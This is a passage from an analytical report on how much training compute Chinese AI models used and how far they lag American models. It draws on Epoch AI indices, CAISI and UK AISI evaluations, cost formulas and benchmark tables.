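The leading American developers generally publish even less about their closed models. When Epoch AI compared Chinese and other training runs in January 2025, it had no compute figures for 11 models it considered important, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it inferred them from benchmark scores. Spending figures also come largely from the press. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* relies on The Information, a technology news site, for the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on training. Meta, by contrast, disclosed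 both the parameter and token counts for Llama 3.1 405B. K3 has the worst disclosure record in the table, but its compute is still easier to estimate than GPT-4o's because anyone can download K3 and see how large it is.

### Experiments and failed runs

A developer uses a lot of compute before the final training run, testing ideas on small models, abandoning runs that go wrong and training some models that it never releases. The best evidence on how much compute this research uses comes from Denain and Wu's (2026) essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

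Denain and Wu had data on two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (the Beijing company behind the GLM models), because both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed in their listing documents what they had spent on compute for research and development. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu reused an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, that estimate is based on media reporting.

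The listing documents don't separate final training runs from the rest, so Denain and Wu estimated that part themselves. They assumed that a developer pays for a model's compute some months before releasing it, and therefore matched each year of spending to the models released in the year that began one quarter later. They took each model's training compute from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars:

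cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The peak speed is in operations per second, and the 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For most models, they used the H800's 16-bit speed. They assumed pre-training utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges. Each repetition used one utilisation and one price for all models, because they reasoned that both depend mostly on the market and the period. As a result, errors don't cancel out across models, and the final ranges are wide.

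The last column below multiplies the two before it.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax's share is the least certain. Much of it depends on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. They describe their median estimate of $18 million as about 40 per cent of MiniMax's total for final runs, but it would be 56 per cent of the implied total of $32 million, so the 22.6 per cent share is a rough estimate. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to 12.2 per cent, close to the other two companies. That is a lower bound, because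 it excludes Hailuo's final runs but includes the research that went into them.

Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its $216 million mainly covers fees to outside computing providers and leaves out the cost of hardware it owns.

All three shares also measure spending rather than computation, and chips do less arithmetic per dollar during research, when they often sit idle between experiments or run jobs that fail. If, for illustration, research achieved half the utilisation of final runs, final runs would still account for a minority of each company's FLOP: 18 per cent at OpenAI, 37 per cent at MiniMax and 22 per cent at Z.ai.

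The cost of one training run can be a badly misleading guide to the cost of developing a model. MiniMax's $141 million is 264 times the $534,700 it published for M1's reinforcement learning, but the $141 million paid for a year's work on all its products, including video. A fairer comparison starts from the $8 million to $10 million that M1 probably cost with its pre-training. If M1 took research compute in proportion to that cost, its share would be $35 million to $44 million, or 66 to 83 times the published figure, so a start-up that budgeted half a million dollars to build its own M1 would have run out of money very early.

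Counting research compute doesn't close the gap between Chinese and American developers, however. By the table's figures, OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final training runs and 35 times as much on research compute as a whole, so MiniMax looks more economical next to OpenAI when everything is counted. Comparing one Chinese training run with an American company's whole budget is misleading, and a lot of the coverage in January 2025 came close to doing that.

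Denain and Wu expected developers behind the frontier to devote a larger share to final runs, because they can learn from the leaders what works and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to show whether it holds in general.

### Reinforcement learning and the text it generates

Reinforcement learning uses compute for every attempt the model generates, including those that don't improve it. Scoring the answers may also require running other models, as it did for some of V4's training.

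Another part of the compute goes into models that are never released, such as K3's nine teachers and V4's specialists. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the specialists covered different fields and different levels of reasoning effort. Neither company disclosed the compute used for these models, and a count of the tokens used to train the final, merged model would not include it.

The omission affects dollar figures more than FLOP figures. In the body of their essay, Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning reaches 5 to 20 per cent utilisation, but in the appendix they assume 1 to 10 per cent. At the middle of those ranges, a GPU does between a seventh and just under half as much arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. Post-training that costs a tenth as much as pre-training, roughly what DeepSeek reported for V3.2, would then add only 1 to 4 per cent to the FLOP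 count. For K3, the estimate from the sandbox count was 2 to 23 per cent.

### Synthetic data

When a model writes training text for another model, the compute it uses rarely appears in any published total. Per active parameter, writing a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as learning from it, so the addition to pre-training compute is

added share = ⅓ × (N_g ÷ N) × (T_s ÷ D)

N_g is the number of active parameters in the model that generates the text, and N is the number in the model trained on it. T_s is the number of synthetic tokens, and D is the total number of training tokens. If the two models are the same size and every token is synthetic, generating the text adds one third to the training compute. The increase can be larger when a big dense model generates text for a sparse one. Generating ten trillion synthetic tokens with Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 would have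 added 30 per cent to the training compute for the Qwen3 flagship.

If a developer keeps only one in five of the documents it generates, the compute used to generate all five should be counted. But if it trains several models on the same text, as Alibaba did with the eight in the Qwen3 family, only part of that compute should be attributed to each model.

DeepSeek's description of V4's training data doesn't give the share of synthetic text. The company reports that it filtered mass-produced machine text out of its web data, because training on other models' output can lower a model's quality. Partway through training, it also added examples of agents at work.

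When a developer trains on text from a rival's model, the developer's compute figures leave out the compute used to train that model. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size, but even a model with 200 billion active parameters would have needed only 4 × 10^22 FLOP to generate that many tokens, less than 1 per cent of the compute used to pre-train MiniMax's M1. Anthropic used far more compute to train Claude.

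### Earlier models reused as a base

Some of these models were made by further training an earlier model from the same company. Counting only the new tokens would halve the estimate of K2.5's training compute, and counting only the stage with a published cost would cut M1's to about a twentieth.

An estimate of how much compute a model's abilities required should include all the training behind the model, but a total of a company's spending should count each base model only once, however many products the company built on it, as Denain and Wu do.

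The compute used to train a teacher model is harder to allocate, because a large teacher would usually have existed even without the small model that learned from it. There is no agreed way to divide that compute between the two models, and published training totals normally leave it out.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can check the size of a model whose weights have been released. The files contain every parameter, and the accompanying configuration file gives the number of layers, the number of experts and how many experts process each token. From these, anyone can calculate the active parameters, so people would quickly discover a false count. For a closed model such as Qwen3-Max, outsiders have to trust the developer's count.

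Outsiders can't tell from a model's weights how many tokens it was trained on, because training changes the parameters' values but not their number. K3's files would be the same size after five trillion tokens or fifty trillion. Outsiders can measure how well the finished model predicts new text, but more training, better data or a better optimizer would each improve the result. They therefore can't use it to separate the effect of extra compute from that of better methods, which is the distinction an analyst most wants to make.

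GPU-hours can't be read from the weights either, but they limit how far a token count can be wrong. If DeepSeek reported V3's 2.664 million hours honestly, it could have trained the model on at most about 23 trillion tokens, 1.6 times the 14.8 trillion it declared. This assumes the chips ran at 40 per cent of their 8-bit speed, the top of the usual range, and an unusually efficient run could have processed more. The limit disappears if the hours are false too, and US agencies have accused DeepSeek of understating its cost. The same check isn't possible for Qwen3, K2 or V4.

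The company accounts that Denain and Wu used are stronger evidence than a technical report, because a company faces legal consequences for false statements in a listing document. But the accounts cover whole companies, so estimating the compute of a single model from them requires further assumptions. Denain and Wu said the main constraint on their work was a lack of reliable spending data, and they hoped the listings then expected from OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide more.

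### Errors that make a model look efficient

A model looks more efficient than it is when its compute figure omits some of the compute used, or when the comparison model's figure is too high. The table gives a plausible size for each error, using cases where enough is known to calculate one.

| Error | True figure compared with apparent figure | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only the last stage of training | 2 to 20 times | K2.5 and M1 |
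| Understated tokens, with honest GPU-hours | Up to 1.6 times | V3 |
| Ignoring attention in the parameter rule | 1.1 times | V3 |
| Ignoring reinforcement learning | 1.02 to 1.2 times | K3, at 30 trillion tokens |
| Ignoring synthetic data | 1.03 to 1.3 times | Qwen3, at one to ten trillion synthetic tokens |
| Ignoring research compute | 4 to 10 times in money, perhaps 3 to 6 times in FLOP | MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI |
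| Overestimating the American model's compute | Up to 5 times | Estimates from benchmark scores |

The errors from attention, reinforcement learning and synthetic data are fairly small. If all three were at their largest in the same model, the published figures would understate its training compute by a factor of about 1.8. An understated token count would raise that to nearly 3, the bottom of the range for R1's unexplained factor. This would require several large errors to coincide and some dishonesty in reporting. The American model's figure would also have to be free of the same omissions, which is unlikely.

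Counting only the last stage of training causes a much larger error, but it is easy to avoid because the developers named the base models in their reports. Research compute is also large, but it distorts a comparison only when one figure includes it and the other doesn't.

It is harder to rule out that o1's compute has been overestimated, and better disclosure in China would not correct this. If OpenAI published that figure, it would do more to settle how efficient R1 was than anything DeepSeek could add.

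## How capable were the models on tests their developers did not choose?

A low compute figure is impressive only if the model is as capable as its developer suggests, and most of the scores given so far come from developers. Independent testers usually found Chinese models further behind American ones than those scores imply. V4-Pro trailed the best American models by about two months on the tests DeepSeek chose, but by about eight months according to the US government's testers. Kimi K3, which came closest to the American models in 2026, was about five months behind at its release.

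### One scale for many tests

A single benchmark soon stops being useful. Once the best models score near 100 per cent, it can't separate them, and testers replace it with a harder one. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may therefore have no tests in common. Exam boards have the same problem with students who sit different papers, and their solution is item response theory. It uses one table of results to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. Applied to AI models, its simplest version is

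p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. When θ equals δ, the model succeeds half the time. Software searches for the values of θ and δ that together best fit all the results, so a model gets a high θ by solving tasks that most others fail. Two models can be compared without a shared test, as long as other models' results link the tests they took.

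The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, reports capability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek's V4-Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4-Pro's. If V4-Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93 per cent chance.

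The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks and adds a slope:

expected score = σ(a × (θ − δ))

Here δ is the capability at which a model scores 50 per cent, and a is how steeply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, makes no assumption about how capability grows with time or training compute. The ECI is a fair test of compute-based estimates because compute plays no part in the score.

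Developers also have little control over which results count. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index draws on 59 benchmarks and leaves out any model with fewer than four results. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' reports for the other 14, which are mostly older tests such as MMLU. Developers can still train their models towards well-known tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make the Chinese models look closer to the American ones than they are.

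### From a score to a lag

A capability lag is easier to interpret than a score, but there are several ways to calculate one. The Substack writer scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leaders reached the follower's present level. The forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' present level. Published figures are nearly always backward-looking.

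The leading models' scores rise in jumps, so another model's score rarely matches one of them exactly. K3 has an ECI of 157.3, between GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2, released on 5 February 2026) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6, released on 5 March). K3 came out on 16 July, so its lag is 5.3 months from the weaker model and 4.4 months from the stronger one. The lag can also be estimated from a line fitted through the leading models' scores. Epoch AI's line has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024 and passed 157.3 around 10 February, which gives a lag of 5.1 months.

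The three answers agree well, but K3's score is uncertain, and Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for it runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Each point corresponds to about 26 days on the trend line, so the lag could be from three to seven months.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, so a ten-point gain may mean more on one part of the scale than on another. This is a problem for the trend line, which treats every point as equal. It matters less for lags estimated from neighbouring models, because that method needs only the models' order and release dates.

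Release dates also introduce error. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited release. If American developers hold models back longer than Chinese developers do, the lag measured from release dates is shorter than the real one. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add another month.

### CAISI's first two evaluations

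In September 2025 CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (the May update to R1) and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, including some on security and censorship. The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every test. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more.

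Kimi K2 Thinking followed in November. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only modestly better than V3.1. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on six of the eight capability tests.

| Test | R1 | V3.1 | K2 Thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 26.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
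| GPQA (science) | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 91.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 75.0 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 91.8 |

"Modest" fairly describes most rows, but K2 Thinking gained almost 14 points on CVE-Bench. It also scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on SMT 2025, a set of problems from a school mathematics tournament. Its GPQA score of 83.8 was close to the 84.5 that Moonshot had reported, so the developer's figure was sound for that test at least.

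### DeepSeek V4

CAISI tested the preview of V4-Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five domains, and published the results on 1 May. It chose its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick tests based on the results. It ran the model on chips it rented, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to check that the setup worked.

Two of the nine tests were held out, meaning their questions were not public and DeepSeek could hardly have trained on them. One was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. The other was CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language.

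| Test | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software, held out) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, held out) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
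| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

CAISI estimated V4-Pro's capability by fitting its statistical model to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. The estimate was close to that for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4-Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

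The two conclusions conflict much less than they seem to. In CAISI's results, V4-Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and was one point behind on GPQA Diamond. Taken alone, those five results would support DeepSeek's conclusion. V4-Pro was 14 to 17 points behind on the cyber test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report.

Training towards familiar tests could explain part of this pattern, since two of the three weak results came from held-out tests. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because V4-Pro also did badly on the cyber test, which CAISI built from challenges on a public platform. The model may have been weaker at long practical tasks and unfamiliar puzzles than at exam questions.

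### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI has an interest in how these comparisons turn out. Its tasks include assessing the state of international AI competition, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented its first DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". The advance commitment to a set of tests partly addresses this concern, because it prevents CAISI from choosing tests after seeing the scores. CAISI has also published results that favour DeepSeek. For example, it found that V4-Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model it considered most comparable, on five of seven tests.

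Epoch AI provides better evidence. It gives V4-Pro an ECI of 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150. The two methods aren't fully independent, because they share several benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. But most of their tests and their statistical methods differ, and both still rate V4-Pro about as capable as GPT-5.

CAISI's weighting of the tests is open to more serious criticism. It gives each domain equal weight, however few tests the domain contains. If CAISI applied those weights to just the nine tests that V4-Pro took, the cyber test and ARC-AGI-2 would each count for a fifth, and each mathematics test for a fifteenth. The three tests on which V4-Pro did worst would then make up half of its score. If all nine tests counted equally, V4-Pro would average 72 per cent and Opus 4.6 would average 77 per cent. V4-Pro would still trail, but the lag in months could well be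 shorter.

CAISI's method also has some smaller weaknesses. The formula assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply, which is unlikely to be true. CAISI responds that this version is simple and predicts results well. CAISI also estimated V4-Pro's cyber score from only a subset of the challenges. It limited how many tokens a model could use on each agentic task, which is probably part of the reason its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers'. The limits were the same for every model, but they may hurt one that needs more tokens to reach an answer.

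Nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench, because it is kept private to stay out of training data, and CAISI had not yet published a detailed description of it. The ARC-AGI-2 result is some reassurance, since a separate foundation built that test and V4-Pro trailed by a similar amount on it.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 with open weights. Epoch AI puts the training compute of an earlier version, GLM-4.7, at 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP but gives no figure for GLM-5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about as capable as GPT-5.2, from December 2025. This implies that GLM-5.2 lagged GPT-5.2 by six months.

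Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, from April and May. But GLM-5.2 solved 42 per cent of PortBench, against 61 per cent for Opus 4.8, and CAISI rated it significantly below even Opus 4.6. On the public SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 87 per cent.

Some of the apparent improvement from eight months behind to six may come from a change of tests. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro scored within about two points of each other on all seven software, science and mathematics tests given to both, though GLM-5.2 did better on the cyber test, with 39 per cent against V4-Pro's 32. CAISI's July results no longer included ARC-AGI-2, on which V4-Pro had done badly.

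For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai that favoured GLM-5.2, whose scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. Epoch AI's figures are less favourable to the model than CAISI's. GLM-5.2's ECI of 152.0 is slightly below GPT-5.2's 153.3, and it is almost nine months behind by the trend line.

### Epoch AI's scores

The table gives the ECI of the main models in the earlier compute estimates, plus GLM-5.2. The last column gives the time since Epoch AI's trend line for the leading models passed each model's score.

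| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3 to 140.8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 139.6 | 135.4 to 141.3 | 6 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 140.6 | 137.4 to 142.4 | 7 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 143.8 | 140.5 to 157.8 | 7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 143.6 to 147.5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 144.8 to 147.7 | 7 |
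| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 146.7 to 149.4 | 7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | March 2026 | 146.0 | 138.5 to 147.9 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, preview | April 2026 | 149.2 | 147.5 to 151.2 | 9 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | 150.2 to 154.0 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | July 2026 | 154.4 | 152.2 to 156.1 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 156.4 | 154.6 to 158.3 | 6 |
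| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, finished | August 2026 | 155.2 | 153.5 to 157.2 | 8 |

These scores date from 1 September 2026, when MiniMax-M1 had no score. On 4 November, Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Scores under the revised index may differ from those in the table, and the intervals are likely to change most. Some of the old intervals look odd, such as Qwen3-Max's, which extends 14 points above its score but only 3 below.

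R1 came closer to the leaders than any other Chinese model in the table. It appeared only four months after the first reasoning models, so the leaders had had little time to pull away. The lag has since risen and fallen without a clear trend. DeepSeek's summer updates gained a lot in a few months, and V4-Flash-0731 beat the preview of the larger V4-Pro, as DeepSeek had claimed.

The lags in the table average 7 months, the same average Epoch AI found when it compared the best Chinese and American models from 2023 to the end of 2025. Over that period, the lag varied between 4 and 14 months, and every model at the frontier was American.

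In May 2026 Epoch AI reported a shorter lag, with the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones since January. This compares open with closed models rather than Chinese with American ones, but the strongest open-weight models in those months were Chinese, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. The same analysis puts the average gap at 8 ECI points. At 14 points a year, the leaders would need nearly seven months to gain that much. The fall from seven months to four may therefore be due more to how Epoch AI converted scores into time than to Chinese developers catching up.

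### Cyber skills

Governments are especially interested in whether a model can break into computer systems. Estimates of GLM-5.2's lag in this ability range from about four to seven months. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) agreed for narrow tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of seven months. UK AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

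The two institutes then tested K3 together, before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and that GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest American models reached it in 20 tasks on average.

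K3 also attacked a simulated company network that nobody was defending. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

By October the leading open-weight model in this field was GLM-5.3, also from Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it six to seven months behind on a version of the ECI for cyber skills. Epoch AI's researchers found that it could still build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped.

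### Kimi K3 on different tests

The choice of tests affects how capable K3 appears more than it does for any other model in the table. Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena* reports that Moonshot acknowledged K3 was still behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but said it was ahead of every other model the company had tested. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

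scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested either image understanding or agentic tasks. None covered cyber skills or long texts, and there was little advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's FrontierMath shows why that matters. K3 solved about 39 per cent of its hardest tier, The Decoder reported, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic came close to 90. In the same week K3 took first place in an arena where people vote on models' web-page code, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Fable 5.

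Independent testers also choose what to test, so their results don't remove the problem. K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The score was comparable to those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and made K3 the third-highest-rated model at launch. scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months from this index, or 2.9 months using trend lines. Agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the index, and Artificial Analysis sets the weights by hand. The ECI instead uses models' results to estimate how informative each benchmark is, and K3's lag on the ECI is about five months.

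K3 also did well on AA-Briefcase, a fully private set of office tasks run by Artificial Analysis, and that result is hard to attribute to leaked questions. In each task, a model works through a large collection of files to produce spreadsheets, presentations and similar documents. K3 came second with 1,543 points, behind Fable 5 with 1,574 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,501. Moonshot's previous model, K2.6, had scored 816. However, K3 was slow, taking nearly an hour per task, and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

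K3 was therefore close to the leaders in office work and web-page code, but well behind them in hard mathematics and cyberattacks. Its ECI of 157.3 averages over these differences. Someone choosing a model for office work would learn more from AA-Briefcase, but a general score is better for comparing capability with training compute, which isn't specific to any one skill.

In October 2026 Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with further post-training. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. K3 had ranked third on that index while trailing by five months on the ECI, so K3.1 Pro's position is not enough to show that Moonshot has caught up in general capability.

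## Did each release do better than its compute predicted?

Most of the releases probably did. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 seem to have used less compute than the field's trend predicts for their scores and release dates. Kimi K3 is close to the trend and could be on either side of it. But gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, also beats the trend when measured the same way, which means much of the effect isn't specific to China.

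### Working backwards from the Chinese model

The unexplained factor requires the compute of an American model of equal capability, which American developers rarely publish. The formula can be turned around, however. With the factor set to 1, it gives the compute the American model must have had for the Chinese model to be merely on trend:

break-even compute = C_new × g^t

If the American model used more compute than this break-even figure, the Chinese model beat the trend. A reader who distrusts estimates of the American model's compute can still judge whether the figure is plausible by comparing it with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A leading American model from 2025 or 2026 could have used less than GPT-4 did, but that would be surprising.

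V4-Pro shows how this works. CAISI and Epoch AI both rate its April preview about level with GPT-5, which came out roughly eight months earlier. V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so with g at 3 the break-even figure for GPT-5 is

9.7 × 10^24 × 3^(8/12) ≈ 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

At the lower value of g, V4-Pro breaks even only if OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about as much compute as GPT-4, more than two years later. With g at 10, the break-even figure rises to 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is much more plausible. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, though it labels the figure "speculative". That estimate leaves V4-Pro with an unexplained factor of 3.3 at the lower value of g and 1.5 at the higher one. Compute estimates are often off by a factor of two, so a factor of 1.5 can't be distinguished from no effect.

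The value of 3 comes from Epoch AI, which found that new training techniques and better data cut the compute needed to develop an equally capable model to about a third each year. The value of 10 is deliberately high, and it matters more here than it did for R1 because these lags are longer.

### Five releases

The table matches each release to the first American model that scored at least as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each lag is the time between the two release dates, except V4-Pro's, which is CAISI's rounded figure. Using the exact dates would make V4-Pro's lag 8.5 months and raise its break-even range by 5 to 11 per cent. K3's compute figure assumes 30 trillion training tokens.

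| Release | Compute (FLOP) | Matched US model | Lag in months | Break-even compute, g from 3 to 10 | Estimate for the US model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, April 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | o1 | 4.4 | 0.7 to 1.1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | Better, by 3.6 to 5.6 times |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | o1 | 6.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | Better, by 3.6 to 7.2 times |
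| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | o3 | 7.5 | 0.8 to 1.8 × 10^25 | None | Probably better |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | GPT-5 | 8 | 2.0 to 4.5 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Better, by 1.5 to 3.3 times |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.9 × 10^25 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 | 2.8 to 4.4 × 10^25 | None | Unclear |

The first two verdicts depend on the same guess about o1's training compute, so an error in it would change both. We can check them against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP and rates that estimate "likely", which is better than "speculative". Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142.0, slightly below o1's 142.8. With it as the reference instead of o1, and g at 3, Qwen3's factor changes from 5.6 to 5.7 and K2's from 7.2 to 7.3. The agreement is reassuring, although the two American estimates could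 both be too high.

Both factors are also too high because neither model quite matched o1. In the same set of scores, Qwen3 has 139.7 and K2 has 140.6, and a slightly weaker American model would have needed less compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 family gives a rough idea of how much less. Its largest model used about 32 times as much compute as its smallest and scored 13.5 points higher, or about 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, Qwen3's shortfall of 3.1 points corresponds to a factor of 2.2 in compute, and K2's shortfall of 2.2 points to a factor of 1.8. With g at 3, dividing by these factors leaves about 2.5 for Qwen3 and 4.1 for K2. The same correction lowers V4-Pro's 3.3 to 2.7.

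The rate of nine points per tenfold increase in compute is a rough estimate. Between the two larger Llama 3.1 models, it is only about 5, which would make the corrections bigger. DeepSeek's R1-0528, the May 2025 update to R1, needs no correction because its score of 142.2 is almost the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. R1-0528 came out three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and used 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which gives a factor of 6.2 with g at 3 and 4.6 with g at 10.

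Nobody seems to have published a usable estimate of o3's training compute. Even at the higher value of g, V3.2 would be on trend only if OpenAI had trained o3 with less compute than it used for GPT-4. If o3 used as much compute as the guess for o1, V3.2's factor would be between 2.2 and 4.8.

K3 is the hardest to judge because both sides of the comparison are uncertain. If Moonshot trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the break-even range starts at 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. With 50 trillion tokens and g at 10, the upper end of the range is 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-5.4 used as much compute as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, K3's factor would be between 1.5 and 2.3 at 30 trillion tokens.

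Some evidence suggests that GPT-5.4 used less compute. scaling01 cites a remark by Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding company Cursor, that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were similar in size to Cursor's own 1.5-trillion-parameter model. scaling01 thinks he meant GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8. If so, GPT-5.4 is about half the size of K3. If it also activates the same share of its parameters as K3, it would have needed about 85 trillion training tokens to reach the lower break-even figure. OpenAI may well activate a larger share, which would reduce the number of tokens needed, but K3 could have used more compute than the trend predicts.

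### Comparing the Chinese models with each other

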